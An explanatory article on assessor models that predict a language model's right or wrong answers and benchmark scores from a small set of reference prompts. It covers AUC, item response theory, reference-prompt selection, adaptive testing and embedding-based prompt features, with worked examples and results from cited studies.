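# Assessor models that predict a language model's benchmark results from a few reference prompts

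## What an assessor model is and what it predicts

An assessor is a model that estimates how well another AI system will do on a particular task. For a language model (a program such as GPT-4 or Claude that writes text in reply to a prompt), the assessor usually estimates the probability that the model will answer a given prompt correctly. Researchers train assessors on the records of earlier tests, and an assessor can be far smaller than the model whose results it predicts.

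Most of those records come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a collection of prompts with known answers, often thousands of them, and a model's score is its average result over the collection. Evaluating a new model ordinarily means running it on every prompt. With an assessor, one can run the new model on about a hundred prompts and predict its results on the rest, using earlier models' results.

### The response table

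The data start as a response table with one row for each past model and one column for each prompt. A past model is one that someone has already run on every prompt. A 1 means a right answer and a 0 means a wrong one. The invented table below has three past models and, underneath, an empty row for a new model.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
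| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| D (new) | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | ? |

A full benchmark run would fill all five boxes in row D. Suppose someone runs D only on P2 and P3, and it gets P2 right and P3 wrong. P2 and P3 are the reference prompts, and the other three are target prompts, whose outcomes have to be predicted. A is the only past model with the same results on P2 and P3, so it is reasonable to guess that D, like A, will pass P4 and fail P5. The outcome on P1 is even easier to predict, since every past model passed it. Guesses based on only three past models are unreliable, but real tables are far larger. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built one with 65 models and 109,564 prompts in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*.

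Whether an answer is scored 1 or 0 depends partly on the scoring rule, which might require an exact match with the expected answer or only that the expected answer appear somewhere in the reply. It also depends on chance, because a language model's output is partly random. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, note that some randomness remains even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove it. Running the same model again on the same prompt may therefore turn a 0 into a 1. This is one reason to predict a probability instead of a yes or no, and it means that even an ideal assessor would sometimes be wrong.

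### What there is to predict

Someone who builds an automated system around D may want to know whether D will get P4 right, because the system may act on D's answer before any person has checked it. People who rank models compare benchmark scores, so they may only need D's score.

A method can do well at one of these and badly at the other. If D's true score is 60%, a predictor that gives 0.6 for every prompt gets the score exactly right but doesn't distinguish easy prompts from hard ones. Scoring D on a plain random sample of prompts has the same limitation, because it estimates the average but doesn't show which unsampled prompts D is more likely to get right.

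A model with a lower score can be easier to predict. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary systems. System A is right 66% of the time and system B 50%, but the predictions for B are much more accurate. Their Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, is 0.029 for B and 0.132 for A (lower is better). A user who can have a person handle the predicted failures might well prefer B.

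What a predictor can use also depends heavily on whether the prompt's column contains any results. Model A passed P4, while B and C failed, and a predictor can use those three marks without seeing the wording of P4. If a user typed a prompt this morning, no past model has answered it and there may be no known answer to grade against, so the predictor has only the prompt's text. Prompt features are numbers computed from that text alone, such as the count of negations or an embedding, which is a list of numbers from a trained network that places texts of similar meaning close together. These features connect the new prompt with older ones that have results. They may also help with P4, but they aren't necessary there.

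Researchers use "unseen" both for prompts that are new only to the model being assessed and for prompts that no model has answered. Krumdick and colleagues use "unseen tasks" to mean tasks on which nobody has run the new model, although the 55 past models in their training data had answered every prompt in those tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, had framed the question more broadly, as how a given system will behave on a new problem. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, hold back a fifth of the questions from all models, so the questions are new but the models are familiar. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2024) study the hardest combination, a new model on a prompt that no past model has answered.

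### Specific, generic and anticipative assessors

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced the idea of an assessor in their 2022 paper. They objected that evaluators reduce test results to averages, which lack detail. They proposed training a second model on the individual results to estimate the probability of a result, given descriptions of the system and the problem. They also wanted every deployed AI system to have its own assessor.

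A specific assessor learns from one language model's results and is used only on that model. Its only input is the prompt's features, since the model never varies. When a new model is released, evaluators must run it on a large set of prompts before they can build its assessor. A generic assessor learns from many models and takes a description of the model as a second input. Either kind can use an ordinary predictor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used, among others, a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote.

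Assessors of both kinds can be anticipative, meaning that they make their prediction before anyone runs the language model on the target prompt. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) contrasts them with verifiers, which check an answer after the model has produced it. A model's confidence in its own answer is not anticipative either, because the model has to run first. An assessor that uses reference prompts can still be anticipative, because the new model has run on those prompts but not on the target prompt.

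*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) used an assessor to screen out prompts that a language model was likely to fail. The task was data wrangling, which means converting dates, names, phone numbers and similar data into a standard format. The assessor was a random forest of 100 trees trained on simple features of the text, such as whether an entry contains digits or starts with one. It rejected prompts on which the predicted chance of success for OpenAI's GPT-3 was below 1%. This removed about 5,340 prompts, or about 22% of the GPT-3 test data. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them, which was 46% of all its failures, and had answered the other 226 correctly. This is an impressive result for such a small predictor, but the domain was narrow and the features were designed for it.

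This was already a generic assessor, covering four versions of GPT-3 and 22 models from Google. It described each model by an identity label or by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). But an identity label carries no information about a model that was not in the training data, and companies often keep parameter counts secret. In 2024, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead described a model by its right and wrong answers to about 100 reference prompts, which anyone with access to the model can collect. Their generic assessor predicted nearly as well as the specific ones on familiar kinds of prompts, but predictions of every type got worse on unfamiliar kinds.

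*From the Zoo to the BULLPEN* (2026) describes a model by the text of its answers as well as by whether they are right or wrong, and finds that the text helps predict properties of behaviour, style and provenance that right-or-wrong marks alone miss.

### AUC, the usual measure of an assessor

Researchers mostly compare assessors by AUC, short for "area under the curve" (some papers write AUROC). The curve in question is a graph, but the number has a simpler reading. Pick at random one prompt that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The AUC is the chance that the assessor gave the higher probability to the first. Suppose an assessor makes six predictions, and someone then runs the model to see what happens:

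| Predicted probability | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Three successes and three failures form nine success-failure pairs. The successes at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all three failures, so six pairs are correctly ordered. The success at 0.5 outranks the failures at 0.3 and 0.2 but not the one at 0.6, which adds two more. Eight correct pairs out of nine is an AUC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

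An assessor can have a high AUC and still estimate the benchmark score badly, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If one halves all six predictions, the AUC is still 0.89, but their average, which is the natural estimate of the model's score on these prompts, falls from 0.55 to 0.275. The true score is 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the extreme case of an assessor that assigns 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure. Its AUC is perfect, but its probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the model succeeds.

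AUC is useful mainly because it allows comparisons between weak and strong models, which is the reason given in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) for choosing it. The Brier score is less suited to this because a model that nearly always fails is easy to predict, so the assessor scores well on it. In the results of Zhou and colleagues, one small Google model answered only about 5% of prompts correctly. The assessor had a much better Brier score on that model (0.022) than on the largest GPT-3 (0.125). But its AUC was only 0.636 on the small model, compared with 0.917 on GPT-3, so it was much worse at telling successes from failures on the small model.

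The AUC also depends on which pairs of results are compared. For one family of ten Google models, the same assessor had an AUC of 0.894 when all their results were pooled, higher than for nine of the ten models individually. The pool contains many pairs that match a strong model's success with a weak model's failure, and those are easy to order. Shang and colleagues therefore compute one AUC across prompts for a fixed model and another across models for a fixed prompt. When they trained on one kind of task and tested on another, the ordering of models often remained fairly accurate, but the ordering of prompts was much closer to guessing. These figures come from the 90th percentile of the models or prompts, so typical performance is lower. The AUC across prompts is the relevant number for predicting where a particular new model will fail.

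### Item response theory, which needs no prompt text

For prompts that past models have answered, there is a method much older than language models. Item response theory (IRT) comes from the testing of people. It treats the language model as the test-taker and the prompt as the test question, and its common two-parameter form gives the chance of a right answer as

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

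Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the prompt's difficulty, both on the same scale. The prompt's discrimination, $a$, is how steeply the chance of success climbs as ability passes difficulty. The two parameters in the name are $a$ and $b$, which both describe the prompt. For a model of ability 1 and a prompt with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, $a(\theta - b)$ is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the chance of a right answer is 1/1.22, or 0.82. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chance would be 0.62. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half, whatever the discrimination.

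A simpler version gives every prompt the same discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts a safe response as a right answer, found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, so its data do not support this simplification. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of a right answer to account for lucky guesses, which makes sense for multiple-choice questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three versions.

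Software estimates ability and difficulty from the response table by searching for values that make the recorded 1s and 0s likely. For a new model, it keeps the prompts' values fixed and estimates only the model's ability from its answers to the reference prompts. The formula then gives a probability for every other column. Krumdick and colleagues therefore count IRT as one family of assessors. In the terms used here, IRT is a generic assessor that describes a model by a single number.

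A single number describes a model's ability only crudely. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the two-parameter formula gives the abler model a better chance on every prompt. In the invented table, C outscores A, 80% to 60%, yet A passed P4 and C failed it. If C has the higher estimated ability, then under the formula this result can only be due to chance. It may be, but A may also be better at the kind of task in P4. Multidimensional IRT allows for this by giving each model several abilities and each prompt its own weights on them.

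Adding more abilities to an IRT model does not help with a new prompt, because there are no recorded results from which to estimate the prompt's difficulty. Standard IRT therefore makes the same prediction for every new prompt, which gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. *Beyond Scores* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.500 for one-dimensional IRT when predicting results on one benchmark from ability measured on another. Shang and colleagues instead compute a prompt's difficulty and other parameters from its embedding, so each new prompt gets its own prediction.

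## Gathering past results and choosing the reference prompts

Training a generic assessor requires the text of each prompt and each past model's result on it. Researchers call these per-prompt results item-level or instance-level records. Overall benchmark scores are not enough, because a score of 60% doesn't show which prompts the model failed.

The results in one column also have to come from the same test, with the same wording and worked examples in the prompt and the same scoring rule. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The scores differ because they came from different evaluation harnesses, the software that sends out the prompts and grades the answers. If the rows of a response table came from different harnesses, the assessor would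 treat differences between harnesses as differences between models.

### Item-level records in 2026

Every Eval Ever is a public repository that brings results from leaderboards, papers and test logs into one format. In 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but its item-level files are optional and exist for far fewer models. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, counted item-level results for 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. To get a complete table, they had to cut the data to 45 models and 16 tasks. They also designed a prediction method for sparse tables, but an assessor that uses a fixed set of reference prompts needs past models that have all answered that set.

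Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues avoided the problem by running every model on every prompt themselves, with a single harness. The result is WILD (Wide-scale Item Level Dataset), the table of 65 models and 109,564 prompts mentioned earlier. Its models come from 26 organisations, and its prompts come from 27 benchmarks and form 163 tasks. All of its cells, about 7.1 million, are filled.

Other collections have more models but are less useful than their size suggests. Krumdick and colleagues point out that the Open LLM Leaderboard has results for thousands of models, but that most of these are adaptations of a few base models. Results from a thousand near-copies of one model are little help in predicting how a different model will behave. WILD's strongest models include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and it leaves out reasoning models, which write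 out long working before they answer. In a small trial with one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predictions did not get noticeably worse when the model used reasoning.

Some columns of a real table are constant because the past models all passed the prompt or all failed it. Such a prompt may be trivially easy, impossible or faulty. It cannot help tell models apart, and it makes IRT software numerically unstable. Krumdick and colleagues drop these prompts during training, then predict the unanimous outcome for any new model.

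### The data of the 2024 study

Pacchiardi and colleagues used two collections. The first was HELM-Lite, a reduced version of the HELM benchmark collection, for which item-level results from 30 models were already public. They kept only the parts with right-or-wrong scoring, which excluded translation, for example. They also dropped parts where the number of worked examples varied between models. This left 4,285 prompts from six datasets, covering mathematics, medicine, law, common sense and general knowledge.

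They assembled the second collection, KindsOfReasoning, from 22 existing datasets. It has 37,529 prompts, about 40% of which are arithmetic problems. They ran 14 OpenAI models on it, from text-ada-001 to a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Because these models all come from one company, the two collections differ in the variety of their models as well as in size.

### Splitting by prompt and by model

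Testing how well an assessor will work on a new model and a new prompt requires keeping both out of its training data. Suppose D is the test model and P4 the test prompt in the invented table. If the training data include the results of A, B and C on P4, the assessor can learn how hard P4 is. Its accuracy on P4 then doesn't measure how well it would predict results on prompts that no model has answered. If the training data include D's results on hundreds of other prompts, the assessor has far more information about D than the reference prompts would provide.

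Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore divided both the prompts and the models into three groups. One group is for training and one for testing. The third, the validation group, is for comparing different versions of the assessor before the final test. For HELM-Lite, with a random division of the prompts, the generic assessor used the table as follows:

| | 2,400 training prompts | 600 validation prompts | 1,285 test prompts |
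|---|---|---|---|
| 18 training models | train the assessor | unused | unused |
| 4 validation models | reference prompts only | compare versions | unused |
| 8 test models | reference prompts only | unused | measure accuracy |

The reference prompts are a small part of the training prompts. A specific assessor for one of the test models would need that model's results on all 3,000 training and validation prompts, while the generic assessor needs results on about 100. The random split of KindsOfReasoning has 21,016 training, 5,254 validation and 11,259 test prompts.

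A random division is an in-distribution test, because the test prompts are of the same kinds as the training prompts. For the out-of-distribution tests, Pacchiardi and colleagues held back whole kinds of prompt. They ran four such tests on KindsOfReasoning, including one that held back all the arithmetic datasets, and three on HELM-Lite, including one that held back all the legal questions. In all seven, the validation prompts came from the same kinds as the training prompts, so they chose the version of the assessor that did best on familiar kinds of prompt. They suggest that validation prompts of a different kind might have prevented some of the overfitting they saw.

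The split by model was stricter. In HELM-Lite, the eight test models were all the models from Anthropic and Meta, so the assessor's training data included no results from either company's models. In KindsOfReasoning, the test models were all four versions of GPT-4, and the assessor was trained on eight older OpenAI models and validated on two more. A random split would have made prediction much easier, because it could have put one version of GPT-3.5 in the training group and a slightly later version in the test group.

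Krumdick and colleagues split their 65 models at random 20 times, each time using 55 for training and 10 for testing. Their list includes 17 models from the Qwen series, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Because only 10 models were in each test group, at least seven Qwen models were always in the training group, so every Qwen model tested had relatives in training. Their results are therefore better evidence about predicting the next model in a known series than about predicting a model from a new developer.

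The number of past models can limit an assessor more than the number of results does. The KindsOfReasoning training data for the random division contained 168,128 results, but they came from only eight models, so the assessor had only eight examples of a model's results on the reference prompts.

### The selection rules

The choice of reference prompts may use only the training prompts and the training models' results on them. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested six rules, which combine three ways of describing a prompt with two ways of choosing among the descriptions. A prompt's description can be:

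- its embedding, which depends only on the text;
- its column in the response table, showing which training models passed it;
- ten numbers from a multidimensional IRT model, which summarise what the prompt demands.

One way of choosing is k-means clustering, which treats each description as a point in space and looks for groups of nearby points. To select 100 prompts, it works like this:

1. Place 100 centres among the points.
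2. Assign each prompt to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its prompts, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
4. From each group, take the prompt closest to the centre.

In the invented table, A and B failed both P3 and P5, and C passed both. The two prompts have identical columns, so clustering on past successes would put them in the same group and select at most one. Clustering on embeddings might separate them if one was about chemistry and the other about law.

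The other way is factor analysis, which assumes that a few hidden factors lie behind the descriptions. In symbols,

$$X = WH + E$$

where $X$ has one column for each prompt's description, $H$ holds each prompt's score on each factor, $W$ shows how the factors combine to produce the descriptions, and $E$ is noise. Pacchiardi and colleagues first fitted the model with many factors. They then kept only the factors that accounted for more variation than a single number in the description does, and fitted it again. Finally they took the prompts with the largest scores, positive or negative, in roughly equal numbers from each factor. For 35 reference prompts and ten factors, this means four prompts from each of the first five factors and three from each of the others. Clustering thus selects typical prompts, while factor analysis selects extreme ones.

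They compared these six rules with two simpler ones. The first picks a random set. The second, "best of 20", draws 20 random sets, trains an assessor with each and keeps the set that gives the most accurate assessor. This takes more computing time but no additional runs of any language model.

### How the rules compared

For each division of the prompts, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried combinations of selection rule, prompt features and type of predictor, and looked for the combination that did best on the validation data. These were the selection rules in the winning combinations:

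| Collection | Test prompts | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| KindsOfReasoning | random | best of 20 random sets |
| KindsOfReasoning | arithmetic | factor analysis on embeddings |
| KindsOfReasoning | causal reasoning | clustering on IRT parameters |
| KindsOfReasoning | logical, spatial and other reasoning | random |
| KindsOfReasoning | world knowledge, common sense | random |
| HELM-Lite | random | clustering on embeddings |
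| HELM-Lite | mathematics | clustering on past successes |
| HELM-Lite | law | random |
| HELM-Lite | common sense, medicine, most of MMLU | clustering on past successes |

No selection rule was consistently best. A single random set won three times out of nine, more often than any other rule, and best of 20 won once. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because the features and the predictor also varied.

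Pacchiardi and colleagues made a clearer comparison on the test models, between the winning combination and the best combination that used a random set of reference prompts. The two were often about equally accurate, and when they weren't, each did better about half the time. But on the arithmetic test, some assessors with random reference prompts had an AUC below 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

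The figure of about 100 reference prompts comes from the same study. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried sets of different sizes and report that accuracy on the test data levelled off near 100, so they used that number throughout. On the validation data, however, accuracy peaked at around 30 prompts in most cases, and in a few it fell when the set became very large. There was no clear trend on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The experiment also covered only one selection rule, clustering on embeddings, and one type of predictor. So 100 seems a reasonable default, though it may be larger than necessary.

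### Why random sets can do so well

Benchmark prompts largely measure the same thing. In WILD, a single factor explains almost 70% of the variance in the results, so a model that does well on one group of prompts usually does well on others. Almost any hundred prompts will therefore give a fair idea of a model's general ability. Choosing them carefully can only improve predictions of the differences that this factor doesn't capture, such as whether a model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level.

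An assessor can also correct for an unrepresentative random set of prompts. Suppose the set happens to be easy, and a new model gets 80 of the 100 prompts right although it would score 70% on the whole benchmark. The average on the sample would be ten points too high. But past models' results on both this set and the whole benchmark are known, so an assessor can learn from them that 80 right answers on this set usually go with a benchmark score of about 70%.

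The rules based on past results also have little data to work with when there are few past models. In KindsOfReasoning, each prompt's column has only eight marks from the training models, so the more than 20,000 training prompts have at most 256 different columns. Many prompts must therefore have identical columns, and clustering on past successes cannot distinguish them.

### Avoiding the occasional bad set

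Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, examine how often a random set goes wrong when one uses its plain average as the estimate of the benchmark score. Most sets give small errors, but a few give much larger ones. The cause is that models tend to fail on the same prompts. If a set contains too many hard prompts, it underestimates nearly all the models at once. Under simplifying assumptions, the typical size of this shared error is

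$$s = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sigma\,\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts in the benchmark, $k$ the number in the set and $M$ the number of models. The spread of one model's results across prompts is $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' results.

For 30 models and 100 prompts out of 4,285, with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and a $\rho$ of 0.4 (both invented values), the shared error is typically 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the models' results were uncorrelated. Testing more models hardly helps, since the error would still be 3.1 points with infinitely many. By the same theory, at least about 6% of random prompt sets would be wrong by more than 6 points on average across the models.

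Ling and colleagues propose a remedy called BestRand, which uses a few "probe" models to check random sets before anyone runs the new model:

1. Draw a random pool of prompts, by default four times as large as the set one wants, and run the probe models on it. The default is five probe models.
2. Compute each probe model's average over the pool.
3. Draw 128 random sets from the pool and compute each probe model's average on each set.
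4. Keep the set on which these averages are closest to the averages for the whole pool.

For a set of 100 prompts, this means running five models on 400 prompts, or 2,000 runs. Someone who already has a response table can take the probe results from it without extra runs. The approach resembles best of 20, but it scores a set by how well the set represents the pool rather than by the accuracy of the resulting assessor.

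Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks, with sets of 2% to 50% of the prompts. The table gives the average error of the estimated benchmark score in percentage points. Like the clustering rules in the 2024 study, Anchor Points, TinyBenchmarks and ZipBench cluster the prompts and select representatives.

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 benchmarks with images or other media | 10 agent benchmarks |
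|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 |
| Random set | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |

On average, BestRand improves on a random set by only about half a point. It helps more by avoiding bad sets, making a large error about half as likely as with random sets, TinyBenchmarks or ZipBench. When the new models differed from the earlier ones in ability, family or date, BestRand still did better than random sets, whereas the methods that learn from past results did worse.

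These experiments put the methods that learn from past results at a disadvantage by giving them only five past models. Those methods improved when Ling and colleagues gave them more models, and with hundreds or thousands, the best were about as accurate as BestRand. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, likewise report gains from choosing informative prompts that don't duplicate one another, except where data are very scarce. BestRand's advantage may also be smaller for an assessor than for a plain average, since the assessor can already correct for a set of prompts that is too easy or too hard.

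### Choosing a set to preserve rankings or to cover skills

Some of the largest savings come from methods that aim to rank models correctly. *SubLIME* (Saranathan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting evaluation costs by 80% to 99% while preserving rankings. It trains a model to predict rank correlation, which measures how closely the ranking from a subset matches the ranking from the full benchmark, and uses the predictions to choose the subset. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, 2026) searches for good subsets with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies and recombines the best candidates. With 50 of about 10,000 prompts from HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, 95% of model rankings shifted by no more than 5%.

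Preserving a ranking is a weaker requirement than estimating scores. If a set of hard prompts lowers every model's score by 15 points, the ranking doesn't change. A correct ranking also doesn't show which individual prompts a model will fail. These results are good evidence that a small, well-chosen set can compare models, but they don't conflict with the finding that random sets work about as well for an assessor.

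When there are no past results, as with a newly published benchmark, one can still choose prompts by their content. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts by the cognitive demands they make. It predicted full Open LLM Leaderboard scores with an average error of 3.2%, using 0.25% of the prompts. Selecting them took less than one eighteenth of the resources previously needed.

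### Adaptive selection

The methods above all fix the set of prompts before testing begins. Adaptive selection instead chooses each next prompt based on the new model's results up to that point, so a strong model can skip the easy prompts and a weak one the hard prompts. In *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) train a selection policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Krumdick and colleagues use IRT.

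In the two-parameter IRT model, a prompt's information about a model's ability is

$$I = a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $a$ is the prompt's discrimination and $p$ the predicted chance of a right answer. Information is highest when $p$ is one half, because the outcome is then most uncertain. With a discrimination of 1.5, a prompt that the model has a 50% chance of passing has an information value of 0.56. If the chance is 95%, the value is only 0.11, and one would need about five such prompts to learn as much.

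The procedure starts with an estimate that the new model has average ability. It selects the most informative prompt, runs the model on it, updates the estimate and selects again. The main method of Krumdick and colleagues extends this to three abilities, including a general one that matters for every prompt. At each step it selects the prompt that will most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions on the target prompts. It therefore tends to select a prompt that reveals something about a widely needed ability over one that reveals a lot about a rarely needed ability.

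Krumdick and colleagues used this method to predict the test models' scores on 112 tasks, without giving the predictor those models' results on these tasks. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 prompts and below 6 after 128. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because they checked each prediction against the model's results on a small sample of 128 prompts from the task. If a model's true accuracy were 50%, a prediction of exactly 50% would still miss the observed score by about 3.5 points on average.

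The adaptive method did better than random selection and the simpler rules, which included two kinds of clustering and an even spread over tasks. From about 64 prompts onwards, the simpler rules were no better than random selection. This agrees with the 2024 study, which compared its rules at 100 prompts. The adaptive method's most striking result is at 16 prompts, where each choice matters much more, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

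Krumdick and colleagues also considered the cost of running each prompt. A prompt about errors in data tables, from one difficult benchmark, costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions. They divided each prompt's information by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, it was expected to use. This reduced the number of tokens needed for an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing only the cheapest prompts worked much worse because those prompts were not informative enough.

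Like standard IRT in general, this method works only for target prompts that past models have answered.

### The price of adaptive selection

A fixed set of 100 prompts can run all at once. An adaptive test must wait for each answer or batch of answers before choosing the next prompts, so it may take longer even if it uses far fewer of them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, lists this delay among the main drawbacks of adaptive testing.

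The other main drawback in the survey is that different models are tested on different prompts. Two models that each get 8 of 16 prompts right may have very different abilities if one had harder prompts. Comparing them depends on the IRT model having estimated the prompts' difficulty correctly, and reproducing the result requires a complete log of which prompts each model received.

The assessor in the 2024 study has a further obstacle, because it receives a model's results as a list in which each position stands for a particular reference prompt. If the new model has answered different prompts from the past models, the positions no longer match. IRT doesn't have this problem, because it can estimate ability from any set of prompts with known parameters. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention adaptive selection as a possible improvement to their method, but it would require a different way of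 describing the model to the assessor.

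## Turning a target prompt into features

The assessor gets its information about the new model from the reference prompts, and its information about the target prompt from features of the text. Word counts take the least compute. Having a large language model rate the prompt on 18 written scales is among the methods that take the most. Features that take more compute tend to capture more information about the prompt, but they don't always give better predictions, especially when the target prompt is unlike the training prompts.

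### Word counts, word vectors and embeddings

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried four sets of text features. The simplest set records how often each word occurs in the prompt, relative to its frequency across the training prompts. It treats "car" and "automobile" as unrelated words and ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same features.

Word2vec and FastText are older methods that give each word a list of numbers, called a word vector. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a prompt gives one vector for the prompt, which handles synonyms but still loses the word order. The fourth set of features came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a network that reads the prompt as a whole and turns it into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.

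Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the four feature sets using specific assessors. Assessors using the OpenAI embeddings were generally the most accurate on familiar kinds of prompt, but they often did worse on unfamiliar kinds than assessors using simpler features such as Word2vec.

This is probably because a detailed embedding makes it easy to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. The 22 datasets in KindsOfReasoning have distinctive formats, such as yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and passages to complete. If a model fails most of one dataset, an assessor can score well by learning to recognise that dataset's style. But this doesn't help it with a dataset it has never seen, and may make its predictions worse.

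An assessor can use just the first part of an embedding. OpenAI trained its network so that an embedding can be shortened from the end and still represent the text well. On familiar kinds of prompt, accuracy levelled off at 1,024 of the 3,072 numbers. On unfamiliar kinds, it rose and fell irregularly with length but peaked most often at around 1,024. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore used the first 1,024 numbers in their generic assessors.

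### Similarity to the reference prompts

One can also describe a target prompt by how closely it resembles each reference prompt. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

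In the invented table, the new model D passed reference prompt P2 and failed P3. Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, and that the target prompt P4 is (3, 4), P2 is (4, 3) and P3 is (5, 0). All three have length 5, so the similarity of P4 to P2 is (3×4 + 4×3)/25, or 0.96, and to P3 it is (3×5 + 4×0)/25, or 0.60. P4 is more similar to the prompt that D passed, which is mild evidence that D will pass P4.

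With 100 reference prompts, this method replaces the embedding's 1,024 numbers with 100 similarities, each to a prompt on which the new model's result is known. In the 2024 study, the winning combination included similarities for seven of the nine divisions of the prompts and the embeddings themselves for the other two. In four of the seven, the assessor also received each similarity multiplied by the model's result on that reference prompt, which gives 0.96 and 0 in the example.

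This is only moderate evidence for similarities because, as with the selection rules, other parts of the combinations varied too. Similarities also have a weakness on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, which may not closely resemble any of the 100 reference prompts.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Since standard IRT can't distinguish between new prompts, one solution is to predict their difficulty from the text. The idea is older than language models: the linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer described in 1973, builds up a question's difficulty from its features. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, apply the same idea to embeddings. Their training procedure is as follows:

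1. Put a short description of the dataset in front of each question and run the text through Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, to get an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
2. Multiply each number by a weight and add up the results to get a predicted difficulty.
3. Use the predicted difficulties in the IRT formula to calculate how likely the recorded right and wrong answers are, averaging over the abilities the models might have.
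4. Adjust the weights to make the recorded answers more likely, and repeat from step 2.

A new question needs only the first two steps. Its predicted difficulty is $\hat z = w \cdot e$ plus a constant, where $e$ is the embedding and $w$ is the list of weights. The chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers correctly depends only on $\theta - \hat z$, because this version of IRT gives every question the same discrimination. Truong and colleagues found that versions with more parameters per question did no better on their data, probably because there were too few models to estimate the extra parameters well.

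Their data covered 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They fitted one set of weights for each dataset and one shared set for all of them. Step 1 includes the dataset description because the shared weights would otherwise be applied to each question without its context.

They then compared these predicted difficulties with difficulties estimated in the traditional way, from real answers. The two gave similar AUCs and similar estimates of the models' abilities on nearly every dataset, in both the training and the test data. Embeddings from a different language model, Mistral 7B, led to the same conclusion. The test questions came from datasets that the weights had already been fitted to, so these results show that the method works for new questions from familiar datasets, which is easier than handling a new dataset.

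Good difficulty estimates are useful because much of the variation in results comes from the questions. In another experiment, Truong and colleagues scored a model on 50 questions and predicted its results on 50 others. Predictions using IRT and the questions' estimated difficulties had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for predictions using only the model's average score.

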